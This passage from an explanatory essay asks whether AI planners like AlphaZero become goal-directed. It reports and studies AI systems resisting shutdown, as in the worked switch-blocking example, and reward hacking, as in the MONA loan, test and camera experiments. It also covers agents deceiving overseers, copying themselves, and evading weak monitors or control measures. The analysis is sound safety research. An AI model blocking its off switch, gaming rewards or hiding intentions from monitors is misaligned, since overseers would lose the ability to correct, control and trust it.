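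The radio-wave example is far-fetched, but the score did depend on the physical machine in the Texas five-in-a-row tournament, where a memory crash in an opposing program counted as a win. Stockfish's developers also use a score that depends on the machine, because they compare versions by playing games on real computers, where a faster program has an advantage. This has been harmless because the candidates are changes that people propose to a chess program. The physical machine always matters somewhat, but a stronger search makes use of it only if the score depends on it and some candidates can affect it.

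A further reply describes a system that only fills in hidden parts of a fixed set of data. If it were powerful and the data described the world, it might work out that it is an AI and that its own computations could alter its data through some unintended path. It might then choose predictions for their effects. The commenter wasn't very confident about this. The scenario depends on a model of the world that includes the system itself, so it doesn't show that computing power alone would be enough to produce this behavior.

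### Putting the world into the formula

The safety researcher Rohin Shah, also replying to Skalse, suggested that the difference might be whether the optimizer has knowledge about its environment. If someone could describe the workings of the world in an enormous logical formula and use an extremely powerful SAT solver to find actions that achieve some goal, the solver would look like a goal-directed system.

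A solver that can fill in a Sudoku could also plan for a company, with no change to its code or strength. Given a formula for the world and the condition that the company's profits double within a year, it would return a plan for doubling them. If fraud satisfies the formula as well as a better product does, nothing in the solver favors the better product.

Another commenter asked about a solver that finds such plans but doesn't carry them out. Shah thought it seemed more like an ordinary solver, while one that acted on its plans seemed to be both kinds of optimizer. The difference is again Karnofsky's missing "execute" step. A person who follows a plan without understanding it performs that step, so a harmful plan isn't safe just because the solver only prints it.

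Shah's example supports Skalse against Bostrom, because the dangerous plan comes from the formula and the goal, and a stronger Sudoku solver would never produce it. The example is less reassuring about general systems, because people who want help with real-world problems have to give the planner some description of the world.

### Training from the outside

Skalse's argument is about what a solver does while it runs. In another reply, a commenter agrees that a solver won't generally turn itself into a goal-directed system, but points out that training can turn it into one. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, might produce a solver early in training and a goal-directed system later. Nobody in the discussion disputed this.

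Whether training makes this change depends on what the training rewards. AlphaZero's training rewarded only results on the board, but some reasoning models learned to cheat because flawed checks on their work rewarded it.

According to the same reply, a solver can go wrong without becoming goal-directed, because every search has an objective, which may be the wrong one. KataGo's overrating of rings of stones is a closely related problem.

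The replies also include a complaint that researchers often use simulations to test methods for acting in the world, then add improvements that make sense only in simulation. Koh's web agent, which relied on resetting copies of websites, is an example.

### A switch in the search tree

A small calculation can separate the effects of the search budget, the model and the available actions. Suppose a planner wins its game with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. Its model includes a 0.1 chance that an operator will switch it off first, which counts as not winning. It can block the switch, with a penalty of 0.01.

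If the planner leaves the switch alone, it has a 0.9 chance of staying on and then a 0.9 chance of winning, so its expected score is 0.81. If it blocks the switch, its expected score is 0.9 minus 0.01, or 0.89. A search that covers two steps, the planner's action and then the operator's, therefore picks blocking. The example is a version of Omohundro's chess robot with probabilities added.

Now change what the planner can represent and do:

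| Model includes the switch | Actions include blocking | Score for leaving it alone | Score for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| No | Yes | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Yes | No | 0.81 | Not available |
| No | No | 0.90 | Not available |

The planner blocks the switch only in the first row. In the second, blocking would lose 0.01 and gain nothing, because the model contains nothing for it to prevent. The last row describes an ordinary chess engine.

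More search changes none of these choices. With a million steps instead of two, the planner in the first row still blocks the switch and the engine in the last row still plays chess. Less search might protect the operator, but only if the value function also leaves out the switch. With one step, the planner relies on its value function immediately after its own action. If it learned its values from games that nobody interrupted, it scores both situations at 0.9, subtracts the 0.01 and leaves the switch alone. If some of its training games ended with an operator switching it off, its values may already reflect that risk, and then one step is enough for it to choose blocking.

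The planner's preference for blocking is also hard to remove by changing the probabilities. It blocks whenever the chance of being switched off, multiplied by the chance of winning, is greater than the value it loses by blocking. Here the product is 0.09 and the loss is 0.01. If the chance of a switch-off fell to 2%, the product would be 0.018, and the planner would still block.

The third row is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the planner also has a line of play that wins with probability 0.85 and finishes before the operator can reach the switch. It will choose that line because 0.85 is higher than 0.81. All its actions are still legal chess moves, but the switch has changed how it plays. In chess this only makes it play a little worse. A system with thousands of possible actions might have many ways to avoid a shutdown, and its designers would have to find and remove all of them.

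The example makes two strong assumptions about the goal. It scores an interrupted game as zero, and it attaches no penalty to interfering with the operator. If the designers gave an interrupted game the 0.9 that the planner expected to earn, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.90 and blocking it 0.89, so the planner would not block it. MuZero's board-game training did something similar by accident, because interrupted games never entered its data. Any penalty above 0.08 for interfering would also change the choice. But a planner with learned values would need to apply that penalty correctly in situations unlike its training, where KataGo's values failed badly.

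Finally, the example assumes that blocking always works and that nobody notices. If the planner's model gave a 10% chance that the operator would catch it and shut it down anyway, blocking would score 0.80, slightly less than doing nothing, so supervision can deter a planner like this one. But if the planner could also block the switch in a less noticeable way, with only a 2% chance of being caught, that action would score about 0.87, more than doing nothing. A larger search budget does matter here, because a longer search is more likely to find that action.

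These invented numbers can't tell us how often a trained system will have such a model or such a goal.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Some of the people behind AlphaZero want to give planners of this kind a model of the world. David Silver led the AlphaZero research, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of useful human data and that the next big advances will come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience.

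They expect these agents to differ from today's language models in four ways. The agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and they would act on the world directly, for example by running experiments with a robotic arm. Their rewards would be *grounded*, meaning they come from measured consequences rather than a person's opinion of a proposed action. The agents would also reason in ways learned from experience, which need not resemble human thought.

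One option they describe for this reasoning is planning with a world model. For instance, a health assistant might consider recommending a gym or a podcast. Its model would include the user, as AlphaZero's included the board, and would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each recommendation and what the user would say next.

This design lacks nearly all the limits that confined the game engines. No final move ends the episode, there is no short list of legal actions, and the reward depends on people and instruments. The search budget is also unlikely to be tight, since Silver and Sutton praise AlphaZero for improving with more thinking time. They acknowledge that the earlier agents never crossed the gap between closed problems with one precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards.

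One proposal for dealing with vague rewards is to let the user adjust them. A neural network would combine measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and would gradually change how it combines them based on the user's satisfaction. Suppose a fitness agent starts with one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. A day with 8,000 steps and seven hours of sleep earns 15 points, while one with 14,000 steps and five hours earns 19, so the agent pushes the user to walk more and sleep less. The user complains of exhaustion, and the system raises an hour of sleep to four points. The first day is now worth 36 points and the second 34, so the agent stops pushing the user to give up sleep for more steps.

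Silver and Sutton consider this a safety benefit because people could correct a bad reward before it did much damage, though they add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. They also expect real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to slow down any rapid self-improvement because they take time to run. But they acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that don't think in human ways may be harder to interpret.

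One benefit they list is that an experienced agent could learn to work around malfunctioning hardware. This ability is also a risk, because an operator's switch may look much like a malfunction to the agent. The planner in the first row of the table worked around such a switch.

### Byrnes's objection

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is heading. He works full time on the alignment of agents that learn from reward and plan with a model. He thinks powerful future AI will have more in common with MuZero than with language models, and this worries him.

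Language models learn much of their behavior by imitating human text, so Byrnes accepts a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it isn't hiding indifference. An agent trained almost entirely on rewards would not get its behavior from people in this way. It could learn a great deal about what people want and feel, but only as facts that help it plan, much as a hunter uses knowledge of an animal's habits.

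Byrnes's simplest objection is specification gaming. The fitness agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker then recorded 50,000 steps and the user slept for seven hours, the day would earn 57 points under the original weights and 78 under the corrected ones, more than any day in the example without tampering. The user might complain again, and the system could stop counting steps. But a capable enough agent could also get more favorable feedback by pressuring or deceiving the user. Byrnes doubts that choosing flexibly among many measurements can help if an agent could exploit every one of them.

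He also argues that a perfect reward wouldn't be enough. A planner like MuZero judges an imagined plan with its learned value function and gets the real reward only after carrying the plan out. Suppose the agent considers copying itself to another server. It has never done anything like this, and its value function mistakenly scores the plan at 0.95. The reward afterward is −1, and training lowers the value of similar plans, but the copy is already running. The same problem arises with a plan to rewrite the reward function.

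Byrnes gives addiction as a human example. Many people avoid a drug they would find intensely rewarding because addiction conflicts with their learned values. Some take medication that blocks the reward. Both choices are sensible for the person, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent overruling it and then editing it.

Developers currently deal with such problems by training an agent, watching it, and switching it off to change something if they don't like what it does. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money. He thinks it will fail when agents plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as one more obstacle. An agent that expects a shutdown could hide its intentions and copy itself somewhere safer, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The switch calculation supports the logic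 of this step but doesn't show how soon an agent will be able to carry it out.

The game programs are good evidence for parts of the objection. KataGo's values were badly wrong in positions unlike its usual games, and MuZero's model was least reliable for actions the program rarely chose. Byrnes's strongest prediction is that an agent of this type that seems nice would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone invents a new technique. This prediction has no comparable support, because nobody has yet built such an agent.

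### Were games just hard to hack?

In one of the longest exchanges under Byrnes's post, a commenter argues that AlphaZero worked so well because games made it easy to build an environment in which the program could not cheat. Training could therefore continue to a vastly superhuman level without rewarding the wrong thing. Mathematics is similar, but programming isn't, as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already shown by cheating.

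The commenter finds some hope in this. If training on hackable rewards mostly produces agents that are good at cheating, developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable agents. That solution might also help align the agents.

Byrnes doubts that the obstacle would hold developers back for long. Human brains learn from reward in the real world, so he thinks better learning algorithms could do the same. Developers could also give a person a reward button to press only once they are sure the work was good. They might ask an agent to earn a billion dollars, then check the bank account and wait before pressing. The commenter objects that keeping people in the loop destroys most of the value of automation. Byrnes replies that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

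He thinks the button would work for profit until the agent could seize it. It wouldn't work for alignment research, because an agent could earn the reward with a convincing but wrong argument, and experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are right.

Developers' experience since then only weakly supports the commenter's hope. Coding agents kept improving through 2026 while audits found some of them exploiting their tests, so unsolved specification gaming hasn't stopped progress at this level. It could still become a bottleneck for longer projects whose results are harder to check. The commenter's point is strong for the game engines, because AlphaZero's clean record came partly from a reward it had almost no way to corrupt. That advantage disappears when the reward is a user's heart rate or a company's profit.

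Another commenter thinks ordinary human feedback would prevent the more lurid examples, because an agent would learn its values early in training, while it was still too weak to force anyone to praise it. Byrnes replies that a capable learner doesn't stay with the first strategies that earned it reward. AlphaZero, for example, learns early that losing its queen is bad but still discovers queen sacrifices later. This reply doesn't resolve the commenter's larger worry that many different goals can fit the same history of rewards, and may lead to different behavior only in situations that training never covered.

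Byrnes assumes that the agent keeps learning while it works, so it would usually correct a mistaken value after trying a bad plan and getting a poor reward. The important exceptions are actions that nobody can undo and situations the agent deliberately avoids, because it never finds out that it was wrong about them. Even in ordinary cases, correction may be less reliable than he assumes, since KataGo kept losing to variations of the ring trick after its developer had trained it on such positions.

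A third commenter suggests that someone sympathetic to Silver might say the reward proposal is incomplete, but alignment is a normal engineering problem that researchers will have time to work on before any agent can do something catastrophic. Byrnes objects that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, and that if it isn't, the research program would produce dangerous agents without a way to align them.

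### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is now trying to build such a system. He left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* noted in June that the company had no product.

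Ineffable Intelligence says its mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence" by building a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, without relying on human data. It has said little publicly about its plans for simulation. Huang and Lin, writing on behalf of Sequoia, one of its main investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests an artificial environment, at least at first. The company's recent hires also suggest this. Kahn reports that several of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and that one also worked on agents that played capture the flag in teams in simulated three-dimensional worlds.

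Sequoia's announcement doesn't mention safety. Neither does the statement from Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has also invested. Ineffable confirmed the new cofounders to Kahn and declined to comment further.

A system that learned only in an artificial world would be closer to AlphaZero than the health assistant is. Nothing in its training would lead its model to include its real operators, their computers or the switch. It would also lack the detailed knowledge of people that language models absorb from human text, so it would be worse at manipulating people at first. But without human text, it would lack what Byrnes considers the main reason to trust a language model's good behavior.

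The artificial world would have to be rich enough to teach general skills, and some of those skills could be worrying. If it contained rivals that could disable the agent, training would reward the agent for preventing that. Once the agent had a model of its operators, it might try to prevent them from disabling it too. It might also learn to exploit bugs in the simulation, as the Atari programs did.

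The investors don't expect the system to stay in the simulation. Sequoia hopes for new medicines, materials and computers, and Sovereign AI expects advances in science and technology. A simulation can suggest a drug, but someone has to test it in a laboratory and then on patients. An agent that learned from those tests would need a model that included them. The main safety benefit that Silver and Sutton describe also depends on contact with real people, because a user can correct a reward only by reacting to what the agent does. If the superlearner first develops its abilities in a world without users, that correction will begin only after the system has become capable.

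## Proposals to keep a general system's planning bounded

The designers of a general system can't leave people and computers out of its model the way AlphaZero's designers did, because the system needs a model of the real world to be useful. They could still try to give it another limit that game engines have. Its reward could stop at the end of an episode, its training could look only one step ahead, or it could do one narrow task at a time. They could also look for a way to make it stronger without changing what it aims for, as AlphaZero improved at chess while still aiming only to win on the board.

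### A general agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose reward stops at the end of an episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator answers each message by typing a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave only by pressing a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step then earns 0.

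BoMAI chooses its messages to maximize its total reward for the current episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a maximum reward of 1, and honest work would earn 0.8 per step, for a total of 8. BoMAI could instead persuade the operator to leave after the fourth step and take over a data center on its behalf. That plan would earn at most 4, because the last six steps would give no reward. If the operator takes over the data center after the episode ends, that can't increase BoMAI's total, because its rewards are already final.

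AlphaGo Zero doesn't show whether confining the reward to one task is enough to make a system safe, because it also had no information about people. The argument for BoMAI's safety holds even if its model includes the operator, the computer and the outside world. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it values games it hasn't started. BoMAI gives no weight to reward after the current episode, so it lacks that reason to resist. However, it has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the episode ends, so it may still seek influence there.

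The room has to be extremely well sealed. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two concrete boxes and two near-vacuums, and types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into a vacuum, explosives destroy the whole setup, though Cohen and colleagues expect the operator's job to be much safer than coal mining.

### What the proof assumes

The room makes influencing the outside world useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI has to learn this. It considers a huge set of possible models of the world and plans with whichever is most probable given its experience. A model in which the reward is the number the operator types could fit that experience just as well as one in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two make different predictions only if something alters the memory, which has never happened. If BoMAI used the second model, it might trick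 the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed the stored number.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favor models that need little memory during an episode. A model's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. Memory is unlimited once the episode is over, so a model that waits until then to work out events outside the room should need fewer cells than one that tracks them during the episode. If β is 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less probable than an otherwise equal model.

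The theorem states that with a small enough β, BoMAI will almost certainly reach a point after which it never plans with a model in which outside influence pays. The proof assumes that:

- BoMAI's set of models includes a correct one.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside influence pays needs more memory than the correct model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. For the second, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten programs from a public leaderboard and found that those for larger environments tended to use larger networks. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

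Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, but less often as BoMAI has less to learn from those episodes.

The guarantee holds only "eventually", so it does not cover the early period. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a system built from a language model would learn in the opposite order, because it would have been trained on text about computers, money and persuasion before its first episode.

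BoMAI's answers may also be false, because the operator rewards answers that seem convincing, which gives BoMAI an incentive to deceive. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. This works only if the mistake does no lasting harm before people discover it, and it could do such harm because people will want to use the answers outside the room. BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

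*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and compares BoMAI to minimax, which is also impractical in its pure form. Chess programmers made minimax practical with pruning and value functions, but nobody has yet done the same for BoMAI.

### Training one step at a time

An agent that books flights or repairs software has to act outside a closed environment. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider it sensible to confine agents to games or to a safe set of actions where possible. They don't expect this to work for general agents, because there are usually many ways to do anything in the real world, so they shorten the training horizon instead.

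MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA gives the action credit only for

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person or another model. It gives approval based on how much it expects the action to help with the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight.

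MONA targets cheating that takes at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose one action has a reward of −0.1 and makes it possible to collect an undeserved reward of 1 later. Ordinary training credits the first action with 0.9 and reinforces it. MONA credits it with −0.1, unless the overseer approves of it. The overseer only has to see no good reason for the action, even without recognizing it as preparation for cheating.

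Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, with the same feedback on each step for both kinds of training.

| Setting | Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests, then code that passes them | Wrote trivial tests and code that passed only those | Wrote more varied tests and better code |
| Loans | Summarize an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Wrote neutral summaries |
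| Boxes on a grid | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The agent in the first two settings was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. One programming problem asked for code to sort a list. After ordinary training, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. After MONA training, its code sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests neither had seen.

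In the loan data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that used only the finances could average 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that much, and the ordinary agent scored more. The ordinary agent also described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

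*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original grid experiment's data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

These results are clear, but the researchers built the settings to invite cheating, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. In a fourth setting, the researchers expected ordinary training to teach agents to rig a series of auctions. The agents tried this but didn't keep doing it, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA would have prevented the rigging.

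### Where the foresight comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues automated this in the loan setting. A frozen copy of the language model made a decision from each summary, and the decision's score became the summary's approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. Approval has to depend on whether an action looks useful to the overseer, because approval based on results rewards any action that produces them, including cheating.

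This also limits what the agent can learn. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty finding such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. If the overseer's approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent that always picks the best-rated action will do at least as well as the expert. AlphaZero became strong by repeating a similar improvement many times, with the rules of the game to correct it. If a MONA overseer used the agent's actual results to repeat the improvement, the incentive to cheat would return.

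Human approval of every step would take a lot of human time, so Heath tested learned approval on the grid. He trained one model to recognize intended behavior and another to recognize cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best agent never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. His training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned to do anything, so its lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval prevents cheating.

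MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but some short cheats would still succeed. When o3 copied a grader's answers in Thaman's log-file task, it first listed the files, which an overseer would probably approve as ordinary work. Copying the answers then brought an immediate benefit, so MONA would have helped only if the overseer had objected to it.

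In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could still detect and correct cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents now often cheat, sometimes while referring to instructions not to. This weakens the case for waiting. But developers would need better checks as well as MONA, because one of MIRI's examples, writing expected answers into code, takes only one step.

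### General ability from narrow services

Drexler proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a narrow task like a chess engine's. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services as people need them, so no single system needs every ability. A translation service may need broad knowledge of people to translate a novel well, but it uses that knowledge only to produce the translation.

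AlphaProof and MuZero-RC are working examples of such services. Both do useful work, and a fault in either is unlikely to affect anything beyond its task.

Combining services can undo this protection. Suppose a company connects one service that proposes ways to raise profits, another that predicts their effects, and a third that carries out the best one. Each has a bounded task, but together they choose plans by their predicted effects on the world and act on them. This is the loop from Karnofsky's sketch with an "execute" step added. Having a person review the plans before the third service acts would restore some protection, but by Gwern's argument, the company would have a reason to remove the review if it slowed the company down.

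### Deliberation instead of tree search

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) described AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a possible pattern for alignment. In that loop, the policy learns to imitate the search. Christiano would replace the tree search with deliberation.

For example, a question-answering system might divide "Should the town build a second bridge?" into questions about traffic, cost and flooding, answer each one, and combine the answers. Training would then teach it to give the combined answer directly, and the next round of deliberation would start from the improved system.

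This proposal is appealing because it doesn't require a reward function for the real world, which nobody knows how to write. If the system starts out close to what people want and improves only by thinking longer, it might become more capable without acquiring a different aim. Christiano offered this as a promising research problem, but had no proof that deliberation would preserve the aim.

Christiano ruled out using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world, because that would not preserve alignment. In the switch-off example, a policy learned from people might almost never block the switch, but the search would find that blocking it scores higher, and training would then teach the policy to block it. AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence for Christiano's loop, but not for using the same search outside Go.

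Go also gave the loop a reliable source of correction. As a commenter on Christiano's post points out, every simulated game has a winner, even if both sides play badly. Deliberation about a bridge has no such result, so a mistake in one round could become part of the policy and affect the next. KataGo's blind spot survived years of training even though the rules decided every game.

Another commenter thinks the hardest part will be making the copying step safe. A network could match the deliberation's answers on every training question and still behave differently on a new one, like the maze program that had learned to seek red things instead of doors.

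### When the outer loop looks further ahead

All four proposals describe how a system chooses actions or learns from them. Developers usually add an *outer loop* that compares whole systems, keeps the better ones and adjusts how they learn. That loop can reward long-term influence even if each system learns only from immediate results.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a simple game. At each step, a learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point on the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step, and always defecting averages −0.5. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way did.

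The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Cooperators scored higher, so the outer loop copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. The outer loop had selected learners that gave up reward now for more later, although each learner's own training still gave future rewards no weight.

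An outer loop isn't always necessary. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated about 80–90% of the time even though it gave future rewards no weight. The learner usually repeated its last action, so a cooperative move tended to follow another cooperative move. The delayed benefit of the earlier move then arrived just after the later one, and Q-learning credited it to the later one.

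Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices could change readers' interests and drive some readers away, so it could improve its predictions by making its readers more predictable. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster.

One proposed defense, *context swapping*, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefits from whatever it did to raise future rewards. This mostly worked in a simple game but failed in a recommender simulation.

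Game engines have outer loops too. Stockfish's developers keep the changes that win more games, and DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings in a similar way. These loops could not select for long-term influence, because no move a program made in one game could help it in the next. A general system's customers, files and reputation, however, carry over from one task to another.

An outer loop that selects among trained agents could easily remove the protection of short episodes. MuZero-RC's training gave it no incentive to do bad work on one attempt to make later attempts look better. But if developers kept whichever version earned the most reward over many attempts, they could select one that did this. Similarly, if a company trained several agents with MONA and kept the one whose customers renewed most often, it could select an agent that made its customers dependent on it, even if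 the overseer had approved every step.

BoMAI has no outer loop in its mathematical form, but someone would have to tune the settings of a practical version. To keep BoMAI's protection, developers would have to judge each version on separate episodes with unconnected operators, and ignore anything the version gained from one episode to the next.

### Losing to less restricted systems

Even a proposal that works may go unused if less restricted systems are more capable. General models have already overtaken AlphaProof in mathematics. Training with MONA almost always yields lower measured reward than ordinary training, and Christiano's method allows only improvements that preserve the system's aim.

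A commenter on Christiano's post estimated how much longer it would take to build a safe general system with a narrow version of Christiano's method than to build an unrestricted one. The commenter gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times and 60% for at most a hundred times. These were one person's guesses from several years ago, and that person was very uncertain about what governments should do in response. Another participant gave about a 50% chance that things would be fine without any coordination, and someone asked in reply what "fine" meant.

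A bounded system can also produce better work, as the MONA agent did in the programming setting. The training reward did not reflect this advantage because the ordinary agent had written its own easy tests. A developer who compared the two agents by that reward would have chosen the one that wrote worse code. MONA's better code would help it compete only if developers had an independent test of quality, which they could also use to catch some of the cheating by ordinary agents.

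Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to be useful first where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitoring. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. A bank might therefore accept a less capable agent, but a company that only wants more sales has much less reason to, especially if its competitors use unrestricted agents.
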